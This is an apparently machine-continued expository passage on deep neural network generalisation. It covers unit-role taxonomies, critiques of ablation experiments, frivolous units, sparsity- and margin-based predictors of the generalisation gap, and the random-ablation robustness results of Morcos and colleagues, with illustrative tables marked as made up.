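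The role mix seems to follow the generalisation gap more closely than it follows test accuracy. Model C classifies 59.8% of new images correctly and Model A 55.6%, yet Model C's role mix resembles that of the networks with large gaps. The mix is still a coarse indicator of the gap, because Zhao and Zhang found no significant differences in it among the pretrained network, Model A and Model B, even though Model B's gap is more than twice the pretrained network's.

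Another problem is that the networks with larger gaps also fit their training images better. Across the six networks, the correlation between training accuracy and the gap is 0.91, and the two rankings differ only in that the pretrained network and Model A swap places. The experiment therefore cannot show whether a large overfitted share goes with poor generalisation or only with a close fit to the training set. Separating the two would require networks with equal training accuracy but different gaps, which label corruption can produce.

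*Role Taxonomy of Units in Deep Neural Networks*, the 2023 workshop paper that introduced the retrieval-of-function test, makes the most general claim. According to its abstract, the ratios of the four types are "highly associated" with generalisation "from two distinct perspectives". The abstract does not give the ratios, the strength of the association or the two perspectives. Because the paper ranks units by the L1 norm instead of feature entropy, agreement with the 2021 experiments would suggest that the pattern does not depend on one score. However, it would not be an independent replication, because Zhao and Zhang co-wrote all three papers.

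Four or six networks are also a small sample for a claim about deep networks in general. If the role mix were unrelated to generalisation, ranking four networks by it would still give the right order by chance one time in 24. With six networks the chance is one in 720, but the 200-class experiment did not clearly separate the best three. Sorting the units by role in a set as large as the 200 CIFAR-10 networks of Morcos and colleagues would give a much better estimate of the link's strength.

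The objections in the next three sections are inferences from the design of the experiments, not findings from published tests of the four roles.

### Accuracy on one class can rise while the network gets worse

Accuracy on the images of a single class (recall) doesn't count images of other classes that the network wrongly assigns to that class. Removing units that support a competing class can therefore raise recall even if the network becomes worse at telling the classes apart.

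Suppose a network has to distinguish hognose snakes, water snakes and frogs, and we test it on 100 pictures of each. The made-up figures below show what might happen if we removed the units that respond to water snakes.

| | Complete network | Without the water-snake units |
|---|---|---|
| Hognose snakes labelled correctly | 58 of 100 | 97 of 100 |
| Water snakes labelled correctly | 80 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
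| Frogs labelled correctly | 96 of 100 | 96 of 100 |
| Accuracy over all three classes | 78% | 64% |
| Other animals labelled "hognose snake" | 20 of 200 | 96 of 200 |

The complete network misclassifies many hognose snakes as water snakes. Without the water-snake units it can no longer make that error, so recall for hognose snakes rises from 58% to 97%. However, it also labels nearly all the water snakes "hognose snake", and its overall accuracy falls by 14 points. Balanced accuracy for the hognose snake hardly changes, going from 0.74 to 0.745.

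The rise from 0.58 to 0.92 in the pretrained network could have happened in the same way. It shows that about 20 units are enough for the network to label most hognose snakes correctly, but not that the network recognises the snake better without the other units.

Balanced accuracy is a better measure, but with 1,000 classes even the average of 0.945 that Zhao and Zhang later reached is possible despite many false alarms. A network that found 95% of the hognose snakes and gave that label to 6% of all other pictures would also score 0.945. ImageNet's validation set has 50 pictures of each class, so the network would give the label to about 48 hognose snakes and about 3,000 other pictures.

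Recall can also put a unit in the wrong group. A unit that pushed every picture towards the answer "hognose snake" would raise recall for that class on both the training set and the test set, so it would count as a core unit without recognising anything. The loss has the same weakness if researchers compute it only on pictures of the snake. Including pictures of other classes in the curves would reveal such a unit, because it would make the network misclassify some of them as hognose snakes.

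Zhao and Zhang do consider that a unit can help one class and hinder another, and they use this to question the claim by Morcos and colleagues that networks which generalise better rely less on single units. They argue that removing a unit from such a network greatly reduces accuracy on the classes for which it is core but slightly raises it on the many classes for which it is confusing, so the overall effect is small. For example, if a unit were core for seven of 200 classes, removing it might lower accuracy by 20 points on each of those and raise it by half a point on each of the other 193. Average accuracy would then fall by only about 0.2 points.

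### What 50 test images can show

In a class with 50 test images, each image is worth two percentage points. The pretrained network and Model 1 have test accuracies of 0.46 and 0.44 on the hognose snake, a difference of one picture. If a network's true accuracy on the class is 0.46, the standard error of the measured accuracy is

√(0.46 × 0.54 / 50) ≈ 0.07

or 7 points. The standard error for 100 training images at an accuracy of 0.58 is about 5 points, which makes it nearly 9 points for the gap between the two. The pretrained network's 12-point gap on the snake could thus be largely due to chance. Model 3's gap of 85 points could not.

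Chance also affects the roles. Every point on the test curve uses the same 50 images, so a rise or fall depends only on the images whose predicted label switches between right and wrong. Suppose that restoring a stretch of units changes the result for five images, and that each change is equally likely to be for better or worse. The standard deviation of the change in accuracy is then √5/50, or about 4.5 percentage points. A stretch with no real effect on accuracy for new images could easily seem to raise or lower it. If the stretch happened to raise training accuracy while lowering test accuracy, its units would count as overfitted, and in the opposite case they would count as generalising.

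To find out how many overfitted or generalising units to expect by chance, researchers could randomly split 150 training images of the snake, treating 100 as the training set and 50 as the test set. They would then rank the units on the 100 images, restore them in that order and assign the roles as usual. Since the network was trained on all 150 images, it should do about equally well on both sets. Any such units would therefore come from chance, or from ranking the units on only one of the sets.

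Repeating this with many random splits would give a range to compare with the real result. If the control usually classed 5% to 12% of units as overfitted, a real figure of 10% could be due to chance, but 40% would be strong evidence that the units respond differently to training and test images.

Splitting training images may underestimate the noise in a network that fits them almost perfectly. At an accuracy of 0.95, the standard error for 50 images is only 3 percentage points. As a second control, researchers could split images the network has never seen. ImageNet's 50 validation images per class are too few, so they would have to set aside some training images before training.

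Some evidence suggests that chance does not dominate the results. Pure noise should produce generalising units about as often as overfitted ones, but generalising units were extremely rare in the 200-class experiment. The large overfitted shares in Models C, D and E are also averages over 200 classes, so random errors in individual classes should mostly cancel out. Averaging would not remove errors that always go in the same direction, such as any effect of ranking the units only on training images.

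### Roles that depend on test performance

Overfitted units and the generalisation gap are both defined by comparing performance on the training and test sets, so the number of overfitted units cannot be independent evidence about the gap.

The connection can be written as a sum. Suppose that with the whole layer switched off, the network gets no images of the class right in either set. Let *a*<sub>*k*</sub> be the change in training accuracy when unit *k* returns, and *b*<sub>*k*</sub> the change in test accuracy. Once all the units are back, the gap between training and test accuracy is

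gap = Σ<sub>*k*</sub> (*a*<sub>*k*</sub> − *b*<sub>*k*</sub>)

For an overfitted unit, *a*<sub>*k*</sub> is positive and *b*<sub>*k*</sub> is zero or negative, so the unit always adds to the gap. A generalising unit always reduces it. A core unit can do either, depending on which set it helps more. Model 3 reaches 0.95 on the training images but only 0.10 on the test images, and this sum must account for the difference.

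It does not have to appear as overfitted units, however. Two made-up layers of ten units can have the same accuracies and different roles:

| | Units | Training gain per unit (points) | Test gain per unit (points) | Total training / test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 10 core | 9 | 5 | 90% / 50% |
| Layer 2 | 5 core | 10 | 10 | |
| | 5 overfitted | 8 | 0 | 90% / 50% |

Both layers have a gap of 40 points, but only Layer 2 has overfitted units. In Layer 1, every unit helps on new images, just less than on the training images. Zhao and Zhang's curves for Models 2 and 3 look more like Layer 2, with a group of units that help on both sets followed by many that help only on the training set. The curves show how the gap is spread over the units, which the definitions alone would not have predicted. They do not explain why the gap arose.

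A stronger test would be to identify overfitted units with one set of held-out images, remove them and measure accuracy on new images of all classes. If accuracy improved more than after removing the same number of randomly chosen units, that would show that the overfitted units reduce accuracy beyond the images used to find them. Another approach is to estimate how well a network generalises from training data alone, as Zhao and Zhang also tried to do. The test set can then be used to check the estimate, because it played no part in making it.

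### Frivolous units

A different way of sorting units does not compare training and test performance at all. Casper, Boix and colleagues (2021), in *Frivolous Units*, asked why adding more units to each layer of a network, which gives it more room to memorise, does not usually make its test accuracy worse. They looked for units that a wide network could do without, and found two kinds:

- Prunable units can be removed without much change to the network's output.
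- Redundant units have activations that are a weighted sum of the activations of other units in the same layer.

Suppose a unit's activation always equals that of unit 1 plus twice that of unit 2, and its outgoing weight is 3. We can remove the unit without changing the output by adding 3 to the outgoing weight of unit 1 and 6 to that of unit 2. Deleting it without adjusting those weights would change the output, so a redundant unit is not always prunable.

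Casper and colleagues measured prunability by removing randomly chosen units and counting how many test images kept the label the network had first given them. This is stricter than checking accuracy, because a network that gains as many right answers as it loses has the same accuracy but computes a different function. They removed units at random because finding the largest possible set of prunable units would take far too much computation. The result therefore measures how easily a network can do without units on average, and a carefully chosen set of prunable units could be much larger.

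To measure redundancy, they recorded the activations of every unit in a layer across a dataset. In principle, the number of non-redundant units is the rank of the resulting table, which is the size of the largest set of units in which none is a weighted sum of the others. Requiring exact sums is too strict in practice, so they used principal component analysis, which finds the main independent patterns in data and allows for small deviations.

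A unit can be redundant without being prunable. Suppose a unit has an activation of 3 and an outgoing weight of 2, so it contributes 6 to an output. A wider network could have two copies of this unit, with weights of 51 and −49, which together also contribute 153 − 147 = 6. Each copy is redundant because it duplicates the other, but removing either one changes the contribution to 153 or −147. If the weights were 2 and 0 instead, the copy with weight 0 would be both redundant and prunable. A unit that responds to something quite different from the other units and has an outgoing weight of 0 is prunable but not redundant.

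### What happens as networks get wider

Casper and colleagues varied the width of each network from a quarter to four times its normal size. They trained simple fully connected networks on artificial data, AlexNet and ResNet56 on CIFAR-10, and ResNet18 and Inception-v3 on ImageNet. Hardware limits kept them from training Inception-v3 at two and four times its normal width, so they also varied the width of a single layer. In all the networks, test accuracy stayed the same or improved as width increased.

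They report the factor by which each measure grows when the width doubles. If frivolous units kept the same share of the network, their number would double too, so a factor above 2 means their share increases.

| ImageNet networks | Growth in prunability per doubling of width | Growth in redundancy per doubling of width |
|---|---|---|
| Across the network versions | 3.15 to 3.86 | 1.79 to 2.20 |
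| Parts of ResNet18 | 3.06 to 4.08 | 1.92 to 2.37 |

Prunability grew much faster than the networks, while redundancy grew at about the same rate. So much of the extra width in these networks went into units whose removal makes little difference. The paper's introduction claims more broadly that frivolous units consistently outpace the growth of the network, which fits the ImageNet results for prunability but not for redundancy.

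On CIFAR-10, the kind of frivolous unit depended on the random starting weights. Casper and colleagues trained AlexNets without explicit measures against overfitting and varied the rule for drawing these weights. With Glorot initialisation, which gives weights with less spread, wider networks were much more resistant to random removal of units, while correlations between units rose only slightly. With He initialisation, which gives more spread, resistance increased much less with width, but units became more strongly correlated and more were redundant. Test accuracy did not fall with width under either rule.

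This shows that a layer's make-up can depend heavily on a training choice even when greater width doesn't harm test accuracy. If Zhao and Zhang's networks differed in their training settings as well as in their gaps, those settings could have directly changed some of the four roles. Comparing networks with the same settings but different random starting weights would reduce this problem.

Frivolous units offer a partial explanation of why width does little harm. If a wide network computes nearly the same function as a narrower one, it should make nearly the same mistakes on new images. This does not explain why the narrower network generalises, which Casper and colleagues treat as a separate, broader question. They also point out that a wide network can compute a simple function without frivolous units, because the limits on its complexity need not show up in single units.

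Frivolous units differ from confusing units. A confusing unit may be essential for another class, in which case removing it would change the labels of many pictures, so it could not be pruned. Frivolous units also differ from overfitted units, which by definition affect training and test data differently. Casper and colleagues found nearly identical results on both.

Redundancy could also distort the sorting into roles. Suppose a core unit has an exact copy whose outgoing weights are all zero. The two units have the same feature map for every image, so they have the same feature entropy and L1 norm, and both procedures rank them side by side. Restoring the copy doesn't change accuracy or loss, but it still counts as a core unit if it is restored in the middle of the core stretch. A wider layer could therefore have more core units without having more units that contribute to the result. Neither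 score depends on outgoing weights, so researchers would have to remove the two units separately to tell them apart.

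## Can units' behaviour on training data alone predict the generalisation gap?

Within one family of similar networks, units' behaviour on training images can predict the generalisation gap to within about 5 percentage points. But many of those networks were trained on corrupted labels, and there is much less evidence that the method works on ordinary networks.

Predicting the gap without a test set would let researchers use all their labelled examples for training, as *Fourier fractal dimension to predict the generalization of deep neural networks* (2026) notes. It would also avoid the circularity of predicting the gap from the number of overfitted units, which researchers can identify only from test performance.

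Zhao, Zhang and Hu (2021), in *Estimating the Generalization in Deep Neural Networks via Sparsity*, predict the generalisation gap from how few of a layer's units matter for any one class. They reason that a network that has learned what partridges look like can recognise most of them with the same few units, while one that has memorised the pictures needs more units because it must identify each picture separately. Muthukumar and Sulam (2023), in *Sparsity-aware generalization theory for deep neural networks*, derive theoretical guarantees from the related fact that only part of a ReLU network is active on any one example.

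### Removing the strongest or the weakest units first

Zhao and colleagues take one late layer of *M* units and rank the units by L1 norm, their total activation, on the training images of one class. They remove all the units one by one in descending order, then restore the layer and remove them in ascending order. After each removal they record the network's accuracy on the class.

With the strongest units removed first, accuracy falls until the network does no better than chance. The turning point of this curve, *E*(*n*), is

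*n*<sub>0</sub> = the smallest *n* for which *E*(*n*) ≤ chance

where *n* is the number of units removed. With the weakest units removed first, accuracy usually creeps up for a long time and then collapses. The turning point of this curve, *E*<sub>r</sub>(*n*), is its peak:

*n*<sub>0</sub><sup>r</sup> = the *n* at which *E*<sub>r</sub>(*n*) is highest

At the peak, *M* − *n*<sub>0</sub><sup>r</sup> units remain. Removing the weakest units first reverses the retrieval-of-function test, so the remaining units roughly correspond to the core and overfitted units together. The estimator works without test images because it doesn't require separating these two types.

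The quantity ζ (zeta) averages two estimates of the share of units that matter for the class:

ζ = (*n*<sub>0</sub> + *M* − *n*<sub>0</sub><sup>r</sup>) / 2*M*

The quantity κ (kappa) is the area between the two curves:

κ = (1/*M*) Σ<sub>*n*=0</sub><sup>*M*</sup> |*E*<sub>r</sub>(*n*) − *E*(*n*)|

If only a few units matter, accuracy collapses early in one order and late in the other, so the area is large. A network that generalises well should therefore have a small ζ and a large κ. Zhao and colleagues average both quantities over all classes and put them into a linear formula for the predicted gap:

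*ĝ* = *a*ζ + *b*κ + *c*

They fit *a*, *b* and *c* to a set of networks whose gaps they already know. Setting up the formula therefore requires test images, although applying it to a new network does not.

The definition of the peak is incomplete for a network that already classifies every training image of the class correctly. Its accuracy may stay at 1.0 while hundreds of weak units are removed, so many values of *n* tie for the highest accuracy. Zhao and colleagues describe the remaining units as the minimum number that gives the best performance, which implies taking the last of the tied values. Taking the first would make it seem that the network needs every unit in the layer.

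### An example with five units

Here are made-up accuracies for two networks, each with a layer of five units. There are ten classes, so chance accuracy is 0.1. Bold marks the turning points.

| Units removed | Network A, strongest first | Network A, weakest first | Network B, strongest first | Network B, weakest first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.8 | **1.0** |
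| 2 | **0.1** | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.0 | **1.0** | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.0 | 0.6 | **0.1** | 0.2 |
| 5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

For Network A, *n*<sub>0</sub> is 2 and *n*<sub>0</sub><sup>r</sup> is 3, so

- ζ = (2 + 5 − 3) / 10 = 0.4
- κ = (0 + 0.5 + 0.8 + 1.0 + 0.6 + 0) / 5 = 0.58

For Network B, *n*<sub>0</sub> is 4 and *n*<sub>0</sub><sup>r</sup> is 1, so

- ζ = (4 + 5 − 1) / 10 = 0.8
- κ = (0 + 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1 + 0) / 5 = 0.16

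If earlier networks had given *a* = 0.8, *b* = −0.5 and *c* = 0.3, the formula would predict a gap of 0.32 − 0.29 + 0.3 = 0.33 (33 percentage points) for Network A and 0.64 − 0.08 + 0.3 = 0.86 (86 percentage points) for Network B. These predictions differ even though the two networks are equally accurate on the training images.

### The test on 80 networks

Zhao and colleagues trained 80 VGG16 networks on CIFAR-100, a dataset like CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes. They varied the fraction of corrupted labels and the measures against overfitting, such as weight decay and dropout. Every network fitted nearly all its training images, while test error ranged from 0.294 to 0.987. This avoids a weakness of the 200-class experiment, where networks with larger gaps also fitted their training images better.

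The researchers kept the training settings the same and raised the corrupted fraction from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2. As they had expected, ζ rose and κ fell. They then fitted the formula to 72 randomly chosen networks and tested it on the other eight. Among the 72, the correlation between predicted and true gaps was 0.979. The formula's error was typically about a fifth of the error from always guessing the average gap.

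For the eight held-out networks, the squared errors added up to 0.023. The typical error was therefore

√(0.023 / 8) ≈ 0.054

or about 5 points. Zhao and colleagues repeated the random split 100 times, and the sum always stayed below 0.035, which corresponds to less than 7 points per network.

That is accurate enough to distinguish a gap of 30 points from one of 80, but not to choose between two good networks whose gaps differ by 2 points. The repeated splits are also weak evidence about other kinds of networks. All 80 networks have the same architecture and dataset, so a held-out network is usually very similar to some of the 72 used to fit the formula. A harder test would be to fit the formula only to networks with corrupted labels and then predict the gaps of those with clean labels.

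The researchers also tried the estimator on two other architectures, MobileNet and ResNet34, and on ImageNet. The ImageNet test is more relevant to ordinary networks because it involved no label corruption, but it included only five networks. A formula with three adjustable numbers can usually fit three networks exactly, which leaves at most two to test it.

### Prediction from margins

The main rival method in the paper comes from Jiang, Krishnan and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Networks with Margin Distributions*. A margin is the distance between an example and the decision boundary, where the network's scores for two classes are equal. The method measures this distance in the space of a layer's activations, with the approximation

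margin = (score of the right class − score of the runner-up) / (how fast that difference can change)

The toy network described earlier gave "cat" a score of 3 and "dog" a score of 2, a difference of 1. Its output weights for the two classes differ by 0, −1, −2 and 1, so moving the four activations a distance of 1 can change the difference in scores by at most √(0 + 1 + 4 + 1) ≈ 2.45. The margin is therefore 1/2.45, or about 0.41, which is the shortest distance the activations would have to move to make the two scores equal.

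Jiang and colleagues divide each margin by the overall spread of the layer's activations, because rescaling the weights could otherwise enlarge it. At each of four layers, they summarise the margins of the correctly classified training images with five statistics, such as the median and the quartiles. They then predict the generalisation gap with a linear formula that uses the logarithms of these 20 numbers.

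They tested the formula on 756 networks, which Jiang (2019) announced as a public dataset in *Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Neural Networks*. The last column gives *R*<sup>2</sup>, the share of the variation in the gap that the formula accounts for in networks it was not fitted to.

| Networks | Number | Range of gaps (points) | *R*<sup>2</sup> on held-out networks |
|---|---|---|---|
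| Nine-layer convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 216 | 1 to 35 | 0.90 |
| ResNet-32, CIFAR-10 | 216 | 6 to 13.5 | 0.81 |
| ResNet-32, CIFAR-100 | 324 | 1 to 75 | 0.96 |

Zhao and colleagues report that their sparsity formula predicted the gaps of their VGG16s better than margins did, and they attribute this to margins having no fixed scale. The two methods look about equal when each is tested on the networks in its own paper. The sparsity formula's correlation of 0.979 on the networks it was fitted to is equivalent to an *R*<sup>2</sup> of 0.96, and the comparable figure for margins on the CIFAR-100 ResNets is 0.97. The sparsity formula is much simpler, with three fitted numbers instead of 21.

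Only some of the nine-layer networks were trained with corrupted labels, and the fraction of labels corrupted was always 20%. The 540 ResNets varied in width, learning rate, weight decay and other ordinary settings, so margins have passed a larger test without label corruption than ζ and κ have. However, the networks also differed in training accuracy, which weakens the result. For example, heavy weight decay gave some of the nine-layer networks a small gap by preventing them from fitting the training images.

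### What label corruption does to the correlation

Corrupting labels widens the gap because the network has to memorise them, but it may also raise ζ for a reason unrelated to how the network learns. Zhao and colleagues remove units while testing on the training images that carry a given label. All 500 CIFAR-100 training images labelled "rocket" show rockets when the labels are clean, but only about five do when the labels are random. The rest show other things, such as apples, tigers and bridges. This mixture will probably activate a wider range of units than 500 rockets would, even in a layer that responds only to what is in the picture.

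The estimator could therefore be detecting mixed-up labels rather than memorisation. To check this, researchers could compute ζ and κ for the corrupted networks using only correctly labelled images. If ζ still rose with the corrupted fraction, the variety of images under each label could not explain the rise.

A high correlation across many levels of corruption can also hide failure within each level, as these made-up figures show.

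| Labels | ζ | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| clean | 0.24 | 30 |
| clean | 0.22 | 32 |
| clean | 0.20 | 34 |
| corrupted | 0.64 | 80 |
| corrupted | 0.62 | 82 |
| corrupted | 0.60 | 84 |

The correlation between ζ and the gap over all six networks is 0.99. Among the three networks with clean labels, however, a higher ζ goes with a smaller gap, so choosing the network with the lowest ζ would select the one with the largest gap. Nothing suggests that this happened in the 80-network test, but the overall correlation cannot rule it out. Separate correlations for each level of corruption would show whether it did.

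In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) warn that a training setting may change both a measure and the generalisation gap without any causal link between the two. They give training on different portions of random labels as an example of a set-up that can produce misleading conclusions. A recent result suggests that this concern is justified. In *An accurate flatness measure to estimate the generalization performance of CNN models* (2026), flatness, which describes how little the loss changes when the weights shift slightly, correlated more strongly with the gap as label noise increased. A measure tested mainly on noisy labels could therefore look more reliable than it would on clean ones.

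Still, in *Position*, Zhang and Louis (2025) found that several measures derived from PAC-Bayes theory, a leading source of generalisation guarantees, typically do not respond to label corruption. The response of ζ and κ is therefore a real result, though it is not enough to show that they explain generalisation.

### Stricter standards

The 2019 benchmark by Jiang and colleagues was designed to expose accidental correlations. They varied seven common settings, such as depth, width and learning rate, with three values for each, which gave 2,187 combinations. They trained the networks to about the same loss on CIFAR-10, and with repetitions and a second dataset the total exceeded 10,000. For each of more than 40 measures they computed Kendall's τ:

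τ = (pairs of networks ranked correctly − pairs ranked wrongly) / all pairs

A τ of 1 is a perfect ranking, and 0 is no better than chance. Because a single influential setting can produce a high τ, they also computed τ among networks that differ in only one setting and averaged the results over all the settings. A hypothetical measure that reflected only a network's depth would have an ordinary τ of 0.362, which means it would put about 68% of pairs in the right order, but its averaged τ would be 0.11.

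Margins did poorly here, with an ordinary score of 0.124 and a controlled score of 0.121. However, the benchmark used only the margin at the output layer, and the earlier margin study had found that the hidden layers were essential. A measure of sharpness, the opposite of flatness, scored 0.484 and 0.516 respectively.

A measure that predicts the gap well on average can still fail in particular cases. Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020) argue that a theory of generalisation should be judged by its worst prediction (*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*). They compared pairs of network designs that differed in one setting, training ten networks of each design from different random starts. For each pair of designs, they calculated how often a measure wrongly predicted which network would have the larger gap. Across 1.6 million such comparisons, each of the 24 measures was wrong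 every time for at least one change of setting.

This is a severe standard, since a measure that works nearly everywhere else fails if it gets one unusual pair of designs wrong. Most of the measures predicted the effect of adding training data. The effect of changing width was much harder to predict, partly because width barely affected the gap. Only 328 of the 4,000 width comparisons remained after the researchers discarded differences that could be noise. Dziugaite and colleagues also distinguish a theory of generalisation from a formula that predicts the gap of a single network. Such a formula can help people choose between models even if it explains nothing. The sparsity estimator is a formula of this kind, so a fair test would be how well it predicts the gaps of ordinary networks that were not used to fit it, such as the 540 public ResNets.

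Zhang and Louis also propose making a small change to training that hardly affects test error and checking whether the measure stays stable. They examined the path norm, a measure of the size of a network's weights, in ResNet-50 networks trained on pictures of clothing with varying levels of label corruption. A tenfold change in the learning rate reversed the relation between the path norm and the corruption level. They also recommend continuing to train after the network has fitted every example, to see whether the measure keeps drifting.

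The sparsity estimator could be similarly fragile because it ranks units by L1 norm, which depends on the scale of the weights. Rescaling can move a unit down the ranking without changing the network's outputs. This may change both removal curves, and therefore ζ and κ. Normal training has no step that rescales units this way, but different optimisers or learning rates might produce different scales.

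### Activations in ordinary networks

The way a network is trained can change the share of its units that matter, even when it generalises well. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) compares two trained networks by removing units from their first hidden layer. One kept its test accuracy above 0.9 until 62% of those units were removed, and the other only until 20% were. The more tolerant network had concentrated its computation in fewer units, so many of the rest were almost unused. The comparison uses all the test data instead of one class at a time, so it does not test ζ directly.

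Other predictors describe the overall pattern of activations without removing any units. Jiang, Foret and colleagues invited researchers to submit measures that predict generalisation (*NeurIPS 2020 Competition*, 2020). Natekar and Sharma won with measures of the quality of a network's internal representations (*Representation Based Complexity Measures for Predicting Generalization in Deep Learning*, 2020). *Predicting the generalization gap in neural networks using topological data analysis* (2022) reported competitive results from linear formulas based on which units are active together.

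Correlations seem to be weaker in varied collections of ordinary networks. *On the Relationship Between Representation Geometry and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.65 between accuracy and a measure of compression in 52 pretrained networks from 13 families, or −0.71 after controlling for size. These figures are only loosely comparable with 0.979, because they relate to accuracy rather than the generalisation gap.

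In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026) trained networks on clean CIFAR-10 labels until all had training accuracy above 99% and test accuracy between 88% and 95%. They then froze the networks and trained only a new output layer to recognise classes the networks had never seen. The sparsity of the activations predicted performance on these new classes only weakly and inconsistently. The shape of the cloud of points formed by each class's activations was a better predictor. Networks with clouds compressed into few dimensions tended to do worse.

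This does not necessarily conflict with the idea that good networks use few units per class, because the two studies measure different things. A network might use a few specialised units to recognise new pictures of familiar classes, yet lack the variety of features needed for unfamiliar ones.

Chou and colleagues also used the shape of the clouds to predict which of two published versions of an ImageNet network would do better on other datasets. They were right in 92 of 126 cases (73%), whereas choosing the version with the higher ImageNet accuracy was right in 37%. The exact advantage is unclear because the 126 cases cover only the 14 architectures for which their measures gave a clear prediction, while the 37% matches 67 of the 180 cases for all 20 architectures.

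A measure that predicts the generalisation gap on clean test images may fail on blurred or noisy ones, even when the classes are the same. Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift*, tested many measures on degraded CIFAR-10 images and found that those that worked on clean images did not reliably work on degraded ones. Some measures that were poor predictors of the gap on clean images were better predictors of the gap on degraded images, and the best measure depended on the architecture.

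## What happens to generalising and memorising networks when units are removed?

Morcos and colleagues showed in 2018 that networks that memorise lose accuracy sooner than networks that generalise as units are removed at random. They also found that units that respond mainly to one class are no more important than other units. Later studies support this second finding for overall accuracy, but the results differ when researchers look at single classes or remove whole groups of units.

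### Removing units in random order

Morcos and colleagues expected removing units to harm memorising networks more than generalising ones. They reasoned that memorising each picture separately takes up more of a network's capacity, so a randomly chosen unit is more likely to hold something the network needs. The reasoning behind the sparsity estimator is similar.

They tested three kinds of network:

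| Network | Training data | Where they removed units |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, two hidden layers | MNIST (handwritten digits) | all layers |
| Convolutional, 11 layers | CIFAR-10 | last three layers |
| ResNet, 50 layers | ImageNet | last three layers |

For each kind of network, the researchers trained some networks on true labels and others with different fractions of the labels shuffled. They then removed units one at a time and averaged the results over ten random orders. They measured accuracy on the training set because networks trained on corrupted labels cannot do well on new images. All the networks started near 100% accuracy and ended at chance.

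In between, the networks with corrupted labels lost accuracy much faster. A larger fraction of corrupted labels did not always mean a faster loss, so the test is better for distinguishing memorising from generalising networks than for measuring how much a network has memorised.

Removing units may not reveal information that a network stores in combinations of units, so Morcos and colleagues also added random noise to all the units at once, in proportion to how much each unit's activation normally varies. As they increased the noise, the networks trained on corrupted labels again lost accuracy sooner, so their fragility is not specific to the loss of single units. One possible explanation is that memorising networks have small margins, so that almost any disturbance changes their answers.

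Among the 200 networks trained on unmodified CIFAR-10, the five that generalised best also withstood the removal of units better than the five that generalised worst, so the effect does not depend on corrupted labels. However, the networks were trained with different learning rates, which may have affected robustness directly.

### Early stopping and model choice

The area under the ablation curve summarises a network's robustness in one number. These made-up accuracies show how it works:

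| Units removed | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 25% | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 50% | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 75% | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| 100% | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Average (approximate area) | 0.62 | 0.43 |

Network A has the larger area, so we would expect it to generalise better. Computing the area takes only training images.

Morcos and colleagues tried using the area to decide when to stop training. In a network learning MNIST, the area began to shrink as training loss and test loss started to diverge, which is when a network begins to overfit. In a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, the Spearman correlation between the area and the test loss during training was −0.728. This correlation compares two rankings and runs from −1 (opposite) to 1 (identical).

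They also used the area to choose between training settings. They trained 192 networks on CIFAR-10, two for each of 96 combinations of learning rate and batch size. The area had a Spearman correlation of 0.914 with test accuracy. They then repeatedly drew 48 of the settings at random and picked the one with the largest area:

| The chosen setting was | Using the area | By pure chance |
|---|---|---|
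| the best of the 48 | 13% | 2% |
| among the best 5 | 83% | 10% |
| among the best 10 | 98% | 21% |

On average, the chosen setting's test accuracy was only about one percentage point below the best available. This is useful, but Morcos and colleagues did not compare the area with training accuracy, which would also reveal settings that train badly. Their correlation is with test accuracy, whereas the sparsity estimator of Zhao and colleagues predicts the generalisation gap, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

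### Dropout and batch normalisation

A memorising network can withstand dropout, which switches off some units at random during training, by copying what one unit stores into a few others. It needs only enough copies to cope with the level of dropout used in training, so dropout may not protect it when more units than that are removed.

To test this idea, Morcos and colleagues trained networks on MNIST with dropout rates of 10%, 20% and 30%, using either true or fully random labels. All the networks kept nearly all their training accuracy until the share of removed units reached the dropout rate. Beyond that point, the networks trained on random labels lost accuracy much faster. Dropout did make random labels harder to memorise, as networks took longer to fit them and fitted them less well at higher rates.

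Batch normalisation had a more general effect. This common technique rescales each unit's activations during training to a standard average and spread over each batch of examples. On CIFAR-10, networks trained with it were consistently more robust to losing units than networks trained without it. Their units also responded less exclusively to single classes, which led Morcos and colleagues to ask whether such specialised units are useful at all.

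### The class selectivity index

To measure how specialised a unit is, Morcos and colleagues average its activation over the test images of each class and compute

selectivity = (μ<sub>max</sub> − μ<sub>−max</sub>) / (μ<sub>max</sub> + μ<sub>−max</sub>)

Here μ<sub>max</sub> is the unit's average response to the class that activates it most strongly, and μ<sub>−max</sub> is its average response over all the other classes. A convolutional unit's response is first averaged over its whole feature map. The index is 0 if the unit responds equally to every class and 1 if it responds to only one.

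Suppose a unit's average activation is 6 for frogs, 1 for ships and 3 for trucks. Then μ<sub>max</sub> is 6, μ<sub>−max</sub> is 2, and the selectivity is (6 − 2) / (6 + 2) = 0.5.

A unit can be informative without being selective. CIFAR-10 has six animal classes and four vehicle classes. A unit with an average activation of 6 for every animal class and 0 for every vehicle class separates the two groups perfectly, but its selectivity is only 0.29. Morcos and colleagues therefore repeated their analysis with mutual information, which measures how much a unit's activation reveals about the class. Batch normalisation lowered selectivity but raised mutual information, so it seems to favour units that carry information about several classes.

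They then removed units one at a time from networks trained on true labels, and compared each unit's selectivity with the resulting rise in test loss. On MNIST the correlation was 0.095, so selectivity was almost useless for predicting which units mattered. On CIFAR-10 it was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less damage. Nearly all of this negative correlation came from the early layers, and there was none in the later layers. In the ImageNet network, selective units were no more important than others. Results with mutual information were similar.

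Morcos and colleagues concluded that highly selective units may even harm a network, and that studying them to understand how networks work may be misleading.

### Damage to particular classes

A few months later, Zhou and colleagues removed single units from trained networks to measure damage that may not show up in overall accuracy. They used AlexNet and ResNet18 networks trained on ImageNet or on Places, a dataset of photographs of 365 kinds of scene.

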